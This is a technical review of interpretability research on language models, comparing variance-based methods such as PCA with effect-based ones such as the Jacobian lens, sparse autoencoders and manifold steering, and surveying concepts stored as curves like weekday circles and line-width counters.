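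On-manifold values can also describe the data more than the model. Frye and colleagues trained a model to predict LSD use from ten other drugs, then trained 1,024 more models, one for each subset of the ten. The average gain in accuracy from adding each drug matched that drug's on-manifold value in the original model. On-manifold values therefore measure how informative a feature is, at least when the model is accurate.

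The two methods suit different legal questions about the census network. A regulator who wants to know whether the model takes sex as a direct input could reasonably use off-manifold values, or simply inspect the inputs. A regulator who wants to know whether the model's decisions carry information about sex needs on-manifold values, but the value for sex can be high even if the model uses only occupation, because occupation and sex are correlated. Frye and colleagues object that off-manifold values are unreliable even for the question of direct input, because they test a neural network on combinations of features absent from its training data, where its output may be arbitrary.

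## Variance and effect on the output inside language models

Whether a direction in a language model's activations matters depends on how much the activations vary along it and how strongly later layers respond to that variation. PCA measures the variance but not the response of the later layers.

### The cost of removing a direction

Suppose we remove a direction v at one layer by setting every activation's coordinate along v to its average. If a token's coordinate was a distance a from the average, a second-order Taylor expansion gives the change in the model's loss, the standard measure of how badly it predicts the next token:

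change in loss ≈ −a × slope + ½ × a² × curvature

The slope and curvature are the first and second derivatives of the loss along v at the original activation. If the model's predicted probabilities are accurate, the slope term averages out to zero, because no small change to accurate probabilities improves them on average. If the curvature also has no systematic relation to a, then

expected rise in loss ≈ ½ × variance along v × curvature along v

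A model gives each candidate token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If moving one unit along v raises only one token's score, by s, and the model gives that token probability p, the curvature is s²p(1 − p).

Here are two directions that each affect one token with a probability of ½:

| | High variance, weak response | Low variance, strong response |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 100 | 0.1 |
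| Standard deviation | 10 | 0.32 |
| Curvature | 0.001 | 10 |
| Change in the token's score per standard deviation | 0.63 | 2.0 |
| Expected rise in loss | 0.05 | 0.5 |

The first direction accounts for 99.9% of the variance of the pair, but removing the second increases the loss ten times as much. Removing the first raises *perplexity*, the exponential of the loss, by about 5%, while removing the second raises it by about 65%.

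Variance times curvature doesn't depend on units, unlike variance alone. If a model wrote a direction at ten times the size and its later layers responded a tenth as strongly, the variance would be 100 times larger and the curvature 100 times smaller, so their product would stay the same. This product has the same form as λb², which measured a component's value in regression. In Jolliffe's cloud-height example, λ was small and b was large.

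Principal components are uncorrelated, so to this order of approximation, the KL divergences from removing each of them add up. The approximation gets worse as the changes get larger. Lowering the score of a token with probability ½ by 2.0 gives a KL divergence of 0.43, close to the 0.5 in the formula, but for much larger changes the curvature at the starting point is a poor guide to the effect.

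### The first token can hold most of the variance

A few coordinates of a transformer's activations are far larger than the rest. In the extreme case, called *massive activations*, single values on a few tokens are a thousand to a million times larger than typical ones. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes them as biases that barely depend on the input and usually occur on the first token, which marks the beginning of the text.

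They prove that one such token is enough to make a whole passage look almost one-dimensional. Let M be the squared length of the first token's activation and R the sum of the squared lengths of the others. Along the first token's direction, the squared coordinates add up to at least M, so the strongest direction in the passage accounts for at least M/(M + R) of the total squared length. If the first activation in a 256-token passage is 100 times as long as each of the others, that share is at least 10,000/10,255, or 97.5%, whatever directions the other 255 point in.

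Removing the contribution of one component of Llama 3 8B's first layer to the first token kept that token's activation within about twice the length of the others, instead of letting it grow to around a hundred times their length. A measure of how evenly the squared lengths spread over directions then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 in the middle layers, where it normally falls to 0.02. Much of the apparent low-dimensionality of this model's middle layers therefore comes from the first token.

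*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that the growth happens abruptly at one layer, after which the first token's activation is nearly the same for every input. From that layer on, the direction of greatest variance mainly separates first tokens from all others and carries almost no information about the text.

It may still have a function. An attention head, the component that copies information between tokens, must spread a fixed total of attention over the tokens. When it has nothing useful to copy, it can attend to the first token, which contributes almost nothing. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reviews the debate over whether this behaviour is an artefact. Some researchers attribute it to the fixed total, while others see it as a way to stop tokens from blending together in deep models. One group proved that it is necessary for a certain class of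 computations.

### Keeping 95% of GPT-2's variance

Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, a small study by a company researcher, tested the rule of thumb directly on GPT-2, whose activations have 768 dimensions. After the third block of layers, two directions held 90% of the variance. Salfati projected the activations of blocks 3 to 8 onto the top principal components and measured perplexity:

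| Directions kept | Share of variance | Perplexity | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 100% | 47 | 0 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 | 1.1 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 | 2.4 |
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 | 4.3 |

Outlier tokens could explain a good part of this. Salfati used passages of 256 tokens. If the first token's activation vector were about 50 times as long as the others, it would account for 90% of the variance. Keeping 95% of the total would then preserve only about half of the variance among ordinary tokens, so it would not be surprising that the model broke down. Keeping 99% would preserve about 90% of the variance among ordinary tokens.

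The 256-direction result is harder to explain away. Even under this assumption, the 512 discarded directions held only about 1% of the variance among ordinary tokens, but removing them tripled the perplexity. Some of the damage may come from projecting at several blocks in a row, since Salfati found elsewhere that errors in early blocks make approximations of later blocks less accurate.

Salfati also expresses importance as variance times sensitivity. He found that the model was about equally sensitive to small noise along all 768 components, and concluded that importance is spread broadly. His measurements fit this conclusion badly, because if sensitivity were uniform, importance would be proportional to variance and PCA's ranking would be correct. The collapse in the table would then mean only that losing even the last few percent of variance does a lot of harm.

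His second argument is that PCA picks the wrong directions. In Mistral 7B, which has 4,096 dimensions, he compared the top 128 principal components with the 128 directions that best predicted the final block's output, and found an overlap of 4%. Two random sets of 128 directions would overlap by about 128/4,096, or 3%, so PCA hardly did better than chance at finding the predictive directions in this test. But his calibration data had only 8,192 tokens, two per dimension, so both sets of directions are noisy estimates.

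### What sparse autoencoders fail to rebuild

Researchers usually train sparse autoencoders to minimise the squared distance between an activation and its reconstruction. This penalises errors of equal length equally, whatever their direction. The formula for removing a direction implies that the damage an error does also depends on the curvature along it.

In 2024, Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their sparse autoencoder reconstructions, then with random points at the same distance from the originals. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions about two to four and a half times as much as the random points did, although the gap was smaller for the outputs of attention layers. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) follows Gurnee in calling these reconstruction errors "pathological". By the formula, the errors lie along directions with about two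 to four and a half times the average curvature.

Part of the gap may have a harmless cause. A random direction in a space of 768 dimensions lies mostly along directions in which real activations vary little, and the model may respond weakly to changes along them. An autoencoder's errors are more likely to lie along directions in which real activations vary more.

The errors could be real features that the autoencoder missed, or artefacts that it introduced. If an autoencoder ignored one direction, its error would be the activation's component along that direction, which is a linear function of the activation. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* therefore tested how much of the error a linear function could predict. The linear function predicted about half of the error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its length. The unpredictable half contained fewer unlearned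 features, and the paper proposes that the autoencoder itself introduces some of it. Larger autoencoders mostly made large errors on the same passages as smaller ones.

The share of variance an autoencoder explains can therefore be a poor guide to what it has captured. In activations like Salfati's, where two directions hold 90% of the variance, an autoencoder could explain 90% of the variance by reconstructing only those two. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a personal research log, reports a milder version of this problem, in which larger models gave higher explained variance at a fixed number of active features, but the reconstructions preserved the models' behaviour less well.

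Testing the effect on predictions avoids this problem but needs a sensible scale. Researchers often compare the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation with the loss when the activation is set to zero. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 3, zeroing raises it to 12, and the reconstruction gives 3.9. The autoencoder "recovers" 90% of the loss, yet perplexity is almost two and a half times that of the intact model. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) recommends instead measuring how much compute it would take to train a model to the same loss as the one with the reconstruction.

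The same paper gives evidence in favour of squared error. Among autoencoders with the same number of active features but different sizes, squared error and the change in predictions fell together along a smooth curve. Squared error can therefore be a reasonable guide when comparing similar autoencoders, even if it misleads in comparisons across different methods or models.

An alternative is to train the dictionary on its downstream effect. An *end-to-end* sparse autoencoder learns features that keep the model's predictions the same when a reconstruction built from them replaces the original activation. This gives more weight to low-variance directions with large effects and lets the dictionary ignore directions that don't affect the predictions. However, the dictionary could also preserve the predictions by sending information through later layers in a way the original model doesn't.

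Features that people find meaningful can account for substantial variance yet have little effect on the output. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied GPT-2 small on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other and the model must name the recipient. Fifteen autoencoder features that responded strongly to particular names accounted for 31% of the variance. Removing one such feature reduced the correct name's lead over the wrong one by 0.7, compared with an average lead of 3.73, and the model still answered 98% of prompts correctly with all fifteen removed. More selective features tended to have weaker effects (correlation −0.56), although fifteen features are too few to measure a correlation precisely.

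### How the Jacobian lens finds directions

The *Jacobian lens* looks for directions by their effect on the model's words instead of their variance. Anthropic's researchers introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They build it for each layer in four steps:

1. Run the model on 1,000 prompts similar to its original training text.
2. At each position, compute the Jacobian that relates a small change in that layer's activation to the final layer's activation at the same position and every later one.
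3. Average these Jacobians over all positions and prompts, which gives one square matrix for the layer.
4. Multiply this matrix by the *unembedding matrix*, which turns final activations into a score for each token.

Each row of the result is a direction for one token in the vocabulary. According to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), a small step along the direction for "spider" raises that word's score more, on average over contexts, than a step of the same size in any other direction. An activation is read by multiplying it by the layer's matrix and listing the tokens with the highest scores.

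Averaging favours directions that always have the same effect. If a step along one direction changes an output by +2 in half of all contexts and −2 in the other half, its average effect is zero. A direction that always changes it by 0.5 ranks higher, even though its typical effect is only a quarter as large. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, express the strength of a direction v as a product:

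strength = average size of its effect × consistency over later tokens × consistency across contexts

The formula does not include the variance of the activations along v. Ostrow and colleagues proved that the directions selected this way can account for an arbitrarily small or large share of the variance.

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) connects the lens to regression. If the activations are normally distributed, the average Jacobian equals the slope of the best linear prediction of the model's later final-layer activations. PCA then ranks directions by their variance λ, the lens finds those with a large slope b, and the effect on actual outputs depends on λb². Like PCA, the lens is therefore incomplete, because a direction with a very steep slope but no variance, as in the first section's model "a + 1000b", never affects ordinary outputs.

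Real activations are far from normally distributed, partly because of the outliers described above, so Ostrow and colleagues reject the regression interpretation. Yan and colleagues calculated the resulting bias for Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, and found it was largest in the early layers, where the lens gives mostly unreadable results.

Variance and effect size are related in practice. Ostrow and colleagues compared lens directions with principal components and random directions in four open models. The principal components had surprisingly large effects compared with random directions, and in Qwen3-14B their effects were as large as those of the lens directions after the first five. The principal components' effects were less consistent. Ranking directions by variance is therefore better than not ranking them, at least for predicting the size of the effect.

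### A tenth of the variance, most of the effect

A vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so the lens directions together may span the whole space. The share of variance they explain is therefore meaningful only if we limit how many we use at once. The Anthropic researchers define the *J-space* as the set of points that are positively weighted sums of a few lens directions, usually at most 25. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 lens directions typically improved the reconstruction of an activation more than random directions did. The share of variance they explained beyond what random directions explained never exceeded 10%.

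Although this total is small, the amount per direction is not. If a 4,096-dimensional activation spread its variance evenly, 25 fixed directions would hold only 0.6% of it. The result therefore shows that most of the variance lies elsewhere, but it does not show that each lens direction has low variance.

The researchers split the model's representation of a concept into its J-space part and the remainder, then compared the two. In one experiment, the model had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers swapped the item's representation for another item's, rescaled all the changes to the same size, and counted how often the new item reached the model's top five answers.

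In a second experiment, the model had to work out an intermediate fact that the prompt didn't state. For example, to say how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it must first identify a spider. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. The table gives the success rates for both experiments:

| What the researchers swapped | New item in the top five answers | Answer changed to match the new intermediate |
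|---|---|---|
| Lens directions for the two words | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the representation | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the relevant lens coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part accounted for a median of 6–7% of the variance in the first experiment and roughly 10–15% in the second. The last row suggests that even the remainder worked mainly by causing later layers to write the concept back into the J-space.

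The first experiment is close to circular, because the method selects directions for their effect on words and the test consists of asking the model for a word. The second is stronger evidence, since "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers also checked that the "spider" direction doesn't simply contain the answer "8". Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth.

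The researchers then removed the ten most active lens directions at each position across a range of layers. They kept the directions for the intact model's ten most likely next words, so that the test wouldn't simply delete the answer. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), an account for general readers, the model still wrote fluently, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in a passage about as well as before, but its accuracy on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. Its summaries and rhyming poems became worse than those of a much smaller intact model. Its performance on mathematics problems suffered much less when it could write out its steps.

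Removing ten random directions from a 4,096-dimensional activation takes out about 0.24% of its squared length, while the ten most active lens directions can hold several percent, so a random control may do less damage because it removes less. The Anthropic researchers used random directions as a control for the reasoning test. In a separate test of how the model describes experiences, they also used disturbances of matched size. These left the model's language nearly unchanged, while removing the lens directions made it flat and mechanical. The swaps of matched size are also more informative than removing random directions.

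Studies of open models find smaller effects in the same direction:

- *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) removed the ten lens directions that best rebuilt each activation. In a Qwen model, 64% of previously correct answers survived, compared with 97% after removing the directions for ten random words. Removing just the one direction for the relevant concept left 72%, so most of the damage came from that direction.
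- *A Bag of Concepts* (2026) tested whether Gemma-3-27B-IT keeps track of who did what to whom. Removing ten lens directions cut the model's margin in favour of the right answer by 28% to 33%, depending on the version of the lens, and removing random directions had a smaller effect.

How much a direction matters also depends on the task. The Anthropic researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The model evidently also represented the language in other directions, which it used for ordinary writing.

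Even a large effect on the output doesn't show how the model uses a direction. In *Does the Workspace Do the Work*, He and Wu (2026) built a small language model from separate modules that communicate through one shared channel. One module might store that Jeff has the football, and another that Jeff is in the room and Bill is in the hospital. When asked where the football is, the model answers "room". Cutting the channel makes the model fail, but it would fail whether the channel carried the name "Jeff" or the finished answer "room".

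He and Wu distinguished the two possibilities by inserting a message from another input, in which Bill had the football and was in the kitchen. If the channel carries finished answers, the model should answer "kitchen", and if it carries the holder's name, the model should answer "hospital". Their main models gave the answer that matches "hospital" in 97% of cases. Two other models that differed only in their training data gave different results in this test, although they had the same accuracy and cutting the channel affected them equally.

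### Structure in activations that the model does not use

Some interpretability researchers argue that we can't find a model's own concepts by studying its activations one layer at a time, however well we fit them. Activations are transformed data, so their statistics describe the data as well as the model. For example, if a model receives two numbers, x and y, that always lie on a complicated curve, the curve will appear in its activations even if the model processes the numbers separately and never uses the relation between them. A method that looks for manifolds will correctly find the curve, but this won't tell us anything about how the model works.

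Methods that look for sparse features have a similar problem. If a model's inputs are red or blue squares and circles, a sparse autoencoder with four features will learn "red square", "red circle" and so on, because then only one feature is active at a time. The later layers might use colour and shape separately. Both descriptions fit the activations perfectly, so researchers have to look at the later layers to tell which one the model uses.

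Even a calculation that the model uses can create variation in the activations that doesn't affect the output. For example, a layer of ten neurons might approximate x² as a weighted sum of their activations. The output depends on only one direction in the ten-dimensional space, given by the weights. The activations also vary along other directions as x changes. PCA ranks directions by variance, so it won't necessarily rank the useful one first.

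In this example, the gradient of the output with respect to the ten activations is the list of weights for every x, so it always points along the useful direction. The Jacobian lens applies a similar idea to a whole language model, where the gradient varies with context.

Defenders of studying activations reply that activations are a sensible place to start because the model's later predictions have to come from them. They also argue that it matters little whether a tool finds "red square" or "red" and "square" separately, as long as people can understand the result. Critics answer that the raw neurons already represent the activations perfectly, and that the point of a decomposition is to find the units in which the model computes.

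Another reply is to include more of the model in the analysis. A *transcoder*, for example, learns sparse features that reproduce what a layer computes from its input, instead of just rebuilding one set of activations. This helps with by-products that the next layer ignores, but if a layer merely rotates the curve of x and y, a transcoder can still learn features for segments of the curve, because it must reproduce the rotated curve. Other researchers want to decompose the model's weights directly, but weights alone don't reveal what the inputs stand for. For example, we can't tell from a classifier's weights alone whether it separates cats from dogs or safe requests from dangerous ones.

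In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual scores don't establish that a feature explains a model's behaviour, since people may be able to describe a feature well even if the network doesn't use it. They cite experiments in which sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests. They require anyone making that claim to intervene on the feature and measure what changes.

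Intervening on a direction can show that it affects the output, but this is a weaker test of whether it is the right direction. If the model responds only to direction u, a push along a direction 37 degrees away from u has, to first order, 80% of the effect of an equal push along u. Many neighbouring directions would therefore pass the same test.

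## Concepts that language models store as curves and surfaces

The previous section's methods mostly look for single directions, which many researchers expect to find because of the *linear representation hypothesis*. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) divide this hypothesis into two claims. The first is that each concept has its own direction in a model's activations. Researchers have found directions for the truth of a statement, for latitude and longitude, and for people's years of birth and death. The second claim is that an activation is a sum of a few such directions, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present. Engels and colleagues keep the second claim but dispute the first, because some concepts need several dimensions at once.

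### The days of the week

A concept that takes up two dimensions may just combine two ordinary directions. Latitude and longitude, for example, each have their own direction, and you can't infer much about a place's longitude from its latitude. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature *reducible* if some rotation of its axes splits it into parts that vary independently, or into parts that never occur together, such as different breeds of dog.

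A circle is irreducible, as the seven days of the week show if we space them evenly around one. However we rotate the axes, knowing one coordinate of a day leaves at most two possible days, so the two coordinates are never independent. Neither coordinate alone identifies every day reliably. Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues measure how much information the two coordinates share at the rotation that makes them most independent.

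They searched for such features with sparse autoencoders:

1. Group the autoencoder's directions so that each group contains directions pointing similar ways.
2. Rebuild the activations from one group at a time.
3. Run PCA on the result and test whether the leading components form an irreducible feature.

In GPT-2, this method found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. In Mistral 7B, it found circles for days and months. The days circle appeared in the second and third principal components of its group of directions, so even within the right group, the direction of highest variance was not part of the circle.

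Engels and colleagues tested whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles by asking questions that require counting around a cycle, such as which day comes a given number of days after Monday. When they moved an activation along the circle, the model's answer changed as predicted.

The circles probably come from the training text. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared together in passages from Wikipedia. Neighbouring months occur together more often than distant ones. Ordinary PCA on the twelve columns for the months in the resulting table gives a circle, without any neural network. As with kernel PCA on a circle, the two leading components are a cosine and a sine of the position around the loop.

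Prieto and colleagues then trained a small autoencoder to compress the word lists, and it also arranged the months in a circle. This arrangement saves space because related words help reconstruct one another, as "December" does for "Christmas". In a simpler test with twelve features, the circle appeared only when the autoencoder compressed them to fewer than six numbers. With twelve numbers, each feature got its own perpendicular direction and there was no circle. A circle in a model's activations is therefore weak evidence that the model computes with it, so the interventions are needed to test whether it does.

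### Counting characters on a rippled curve

Many texts have a fixed line width, so a model that predicts the next token has to predict line breaks. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They removed the line breaks from prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. The model predicted the breaks correctly by the third line, although it receives only tokens, not the visual layout. It has to track the number of characters in the current line, infer the line width from earlier lines, and compare the space left with the length of the next word.

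A weighted sum of the activation's coordinates predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985 after the second layer or so. This doesn't establish that the model stores the count along a single direction, because a curve that climbs steadily in one direction while winding through others can give the same result. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the averages. Six components held 95% of the variance. In the first three components, the averages form a twisting curve like a helix, and in the next three a more complicated one. The curve's intrinsic dimension is one, since the count alone locates each point on it, but it extends mainly through six dimensions.

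The model uses these six dimensions to predict line breaks. Setting them to zero substantially worsened its predictions only when the next token was a line break. Replacing their values with the averages for a different count made the model break the line, or not, as if the line had that length.

#### Comparing two curves

An attention head computes how much to attend to an earlier token by multiplying the current token's activation and the earlier token's activation by separate matrices, then taking the dot product of the results. Here, the current token's activation encodes the character count, and the activation at the previous line break encodes the line width.

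If each quantity had only one dimension, the dot product could only multiply them. A line with 45 of its 50 characters used would score 45 × 50 = 2,250, and a line with 60 of its 100 characters used would score 60 × 100 = 6,000, even though the first line is almost full and the second has 40 characters left.

A circle solves this. Suppose that each character turns the point by 2 degrees, and that the head's matrices rotate the count forward by five characters' worth. The dot product is then

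cos(2° × (width − count − 5))

This equals 1 for the line with five characters left and 0.34 for the line with 40 left. It depends only on the gap, so one head works for every line width.

Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that align a language model's curves for character count and line width. In the residual stream, the directions for a count and the same width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After the head's transformation, the similarity is close to 1, and it peaks where the count is slightly less than the width.

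The score falls on both sides of its peak, so one head can give nearly the same output for 5 and 17 characters remaining. The model therefore uses several heads with different offsets. Each head's output is close to a straight line, but the sum of the outputs is a two-dimensional curve that separates all the values.

The model uses curves earlier in this task, but the final step is simpler and close to the linear view. Late in the network, the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, and a flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, that boundary ranked a position with a line break above one without a break 91% of the time.

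#### Why the ripples matter

The curve bends back and forth as it goes round, so two distant counts can have more similar directions than two closer counts. These bends appear in the later principal components, so someone using the rule of thumb might discard them as noise.

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the ripples are a compromise between using few dimensions and keeping the counts distinct. Ideally, the activation for each count would be similar to those for neighbouring counts and perpendicular to all the others, but that takes about as many dimensions as there are counts. A line takes only one dimension, but 150 counts on it must either be very close together or have activations of very different lengths. A rippled curve in a few dimensions keeps the activations at similar lengths and the neighbouring counts apart.

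A simplified curve shows how much a minor component can contribute. Suppose the count moves a point around three circles at once, each in its own pair of dimensions, going once, twice and three times around. If a pair goes round k times and holds a share w of the variance, it contributes in proportion to wk² to the squared distance between neighbouring counts:

| Times around | Share of variance | w × k² | Share of the squared distance between neighbours |
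|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.7 | 29% |
| 2 | 20% | 0.8 | 33% |
| 3 | 10% | 0.9 | 38% |

A cut-off at 90% of the variance would remove the pair that separates neighbouring counts the most. Neighbours on this curve are about 1.5 times as far apart as on a plain circle with the same variance.

In a simulation, Gurnee and colleagues placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, made each point attract its near neighbours and repel the rest, and got similar ripples. Their replacement experiment changed all six dimensions together, so the case for the ripples in particular rests mostly on this geometric argument.

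#### Other ordered quantities

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for similar curves in three smaller open models. They studied bracket nesting depth, Python indentation, table rows and columns, and the size of numbers.

For bracket depth and table columns, the first principal component of the averages accounted for over 90% of the variance, which Bassi and Tomar interpret as a one-dimensional manifold. That interpretation may be too strong for brackets. In the smallest model, the average for depth 0 pointed in its own direction, and those for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical. One outlier among identical points would put all the variance in one component without forming an ordered curve.

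The size of numbers needed four or five components and showed no clear order. Swapping the top three directions between tokens damaged the readout of every quantity far more than swapping random directions, but Bassi and Tomar did not test whether the swaps changed what the models wrote.

### When one direction is enough

A language model may represent a concept as a curve in its activations but not use that curve in a particular calculation. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, 2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct prompts ending with phrases such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". The activations for the numbers lie on a curve, visible in the first and third principal components, but they could control the answer through a single direction for each number.

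They found the calculation by copying parts of the activations from one prompt to another:

1. At the first number's position, the activation's coordinate along one direction rises with the size of the number, roughly like its logarithm.
2. One attention head copies this coordinate to the second number's position, onto a new direction almost perpendicular to the one that encodes the second number.
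3. The two numbers are now the coordinates of a point in a plane, and a straight line separates the cases in which the first is larger from those in which the second is.
4. Neurons in the next two layers turn this into the answer. Some respond only to certain ranges of the two numbers, and later ones combine their outputs into a verdict for the whole range.

The result is the position of the larger number. Copying the first number's coordinate from a prompt with 99 and 61 into one with 12 and 61 made the model answer 12. Swapping that coordinate changed the answer as predicted in 94% of new examples.

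High variance did not reliably identify a direction that changed the answer. The first principal component worked at the second number's position but had little effect at the first number's position, where the researchers had to train a direction to change the answer.

The two studies differ largely because of their tasks. To find the larger of two numbers, a model needs only the sign of their difference, which it can get by subtracting one coordinate from the other if each coordinate rises with its number. An attention head that detects the end of a line needs a score that peaks at a particular small gap, and a product of two single coordinates can't provide one. Hindupur and colleagues limit their claim to quantities on a number line and accept that cyclic concepts such as weekdays may need a curve.

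The experiment leaves open whether the curve matters. The copying tests used numbers at least 10 apart, so they give little evidence about how the model tells 47 from 48, where ripples would help most. The researchers show that their directions are enough to change the answer, but don't claim that the model needs them. Directions trained to change an answer can also work through shortcuts that the model doesn't normally use. With 16 training examples, the trained direction worked on all of them but on only 69% of new ones, so the researchers used 128 examples. In tests with three numbers, copying single directions shifted the model's scores but seldom changed its answer.

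### The night sky, if the prompt asks for it

In other cases, a meaningful surface appears in the directions of highest variance. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, looked for a map of the night sky in seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. They put the names of 188 objects (85 bright stars, 88 constellations and 15 others) into 25 unfinished sentences that didn't mention coordinates, such as "in star atlases X lies close to".

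For each layer, a linear function was fitted to predict the objects' true positions on a sphere from the top eight principal components of the activations at the last token. On objects left out of the fit, the best layers in six of the seven models predicted 65% to 85% of the variation in position, with a median error of 12 to 21 degrees. Random guessing would give a median error of 90 degrees, and a typical constellation has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees.

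Berdnikov and Liokumovich also tested whether the models store a flat chart instead, with the sky's equivalents of longitude and latitude as its axes. On such a chart, stars on either side of the line where longitude jumps from 360 to 0 degrees would be far apart. They found no sign of this in the distances between activations.

The map depended on the prompt. With generic sentences about the same objects, such as "the temperature of X is", the top eight components contained almost no information about position. The top 32 contained a little, which faded in later layers.

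Variance along a direction is averaged over the chosen inputs, so these components depend on the prompts as well as the model. In several models, the only direction with more variance than the map's directions separated stars from constellations, a difference that was present because the researchers had included both. In the later layers of Mistral Large 2, another strong direction tracked the last word of the sentence. The researchers also kept only the types of prompt that gave better results, so the map may be less prominent with other prompts.

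We don't know what the models use the map for, because the study did not intervene on it. When asked directly for coordinates, the models that reason before answering placed most stars and other single objects within one degree of their true positions, far more accurately than the map allows. The seventh model, gpt-oss-120b, had almost no map but still placed over 70% of the objects within one degree.

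### How sparse autoencoders break up a curve

Each feature of a sparse autoencoder is a single direction with a positive weight, so no one feature can represent a whole curve. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways the autoencoder can still capture one. It can use a small group of directions that together span the space containing the curve, or it can tile the curve with many directions, each active on a short stretch.

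Three directions 120 degrees apart are enough to rebuild every point on a circle exactly, with at most two active at a time. With 20 evenly spaced directions and only one active at a time, the average squared error is about 0.8%. Training penalises active features, so a large dictionary may tile the circle this way despite the small error. Each direction then describes only one arc, so you can't tell from a single feature that there is a circle.

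In the line-break study, ten features covered character counts from 1 to 150. One was active at around 35 to 55 and another at 45 to 65, and the ranges widened as the count grew. Most counts activated two features at once. The curve rebuilt from the ten features was close to the true one, with slight kinks at the feature directions. Gurnee and colleagues treat the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing, but say that breaking a model into so many pieces imposes a "complexity tax" on anyone trying to understand it.

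One fix is to group the directions after training, as Engels and colleagues did for the days of the week. Their simplest method links any two directions whose cosine similarity is above a threshold, so neighbouring directions form a chain around the whole circle. But this method would miss the three-direction solution, because those directions are 120 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of −0.5.

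Another approach is to fit the curve directly. Gurnee and colleagues did this by averaging activations for each count, but the method requires knowing the variable in advance and takes a lot of researchers' time. They hope for methods that discover curves and other shapes without researchers specifying what to look for.

A third option is to train a separate linear readout for each value and study the readouts together. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Shape of Beliefs*. Llama-3.2-1B was given numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and after about 100 of them its predictions roughly matched that distribution. Readouts trained to identify the distribution's mean from the activations were 87% to 99% accurate, depending on the layer, and neighbouring means had similar readouts. But a readout trained to tell a mean of 300 from one of 350 worked less and less well on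 higher means, as we would expect if the activations follow a curve.

### Steering along a curve

Adding a steering vector moves an activation in a straight line. If the concept lies on a curve, the line leaves the curve. On a circle of radius 1 with seven evenly spaced days, the midpoint of the line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre, where the activation resembles no day in particular. The midpoint of the shorter arc between the same two days is halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday.

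Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two routes in Llama 3.1 8B, using questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. Their method, *manifold steering*, has three steps:

1. Reduce the activations at one layer to 64 dimensions with PCA, and average those that share a correct answer.
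2. Fit a smooth curve through the averages in their known order.
3. Replace the model's activation with points along the curve, from the starting value to the target.

The model's answer moved along the curve through the days in order, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along the straight line, the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any day.

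The researchers also fitted a curve to the model's ordinary output probabilities and measured how far steering took the outputs away from it. They then ran a reverse test. They started from a path along the output curve, searched for activations that would produce it, and measured how closely those activations followed the activation curve, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Concept | Departure from normal outputs, steering along the curve | Departure, steering in a straight line | Match to the activation curve, reverse test | Match, straight line |
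|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The result of the first comparison is partly built in, because the curve from Monday to Thursday passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, and an average from prompts whose answer is Tuesday should make the model answer "Tuesday". The reverse test is stronger because the search didn't use the fitted curve, although it stayed within 32 of the 64 dimensions. For ages, the match was only moderate. Both routes end at the same point, so the advantage of the curve is in the values between the endpoints.

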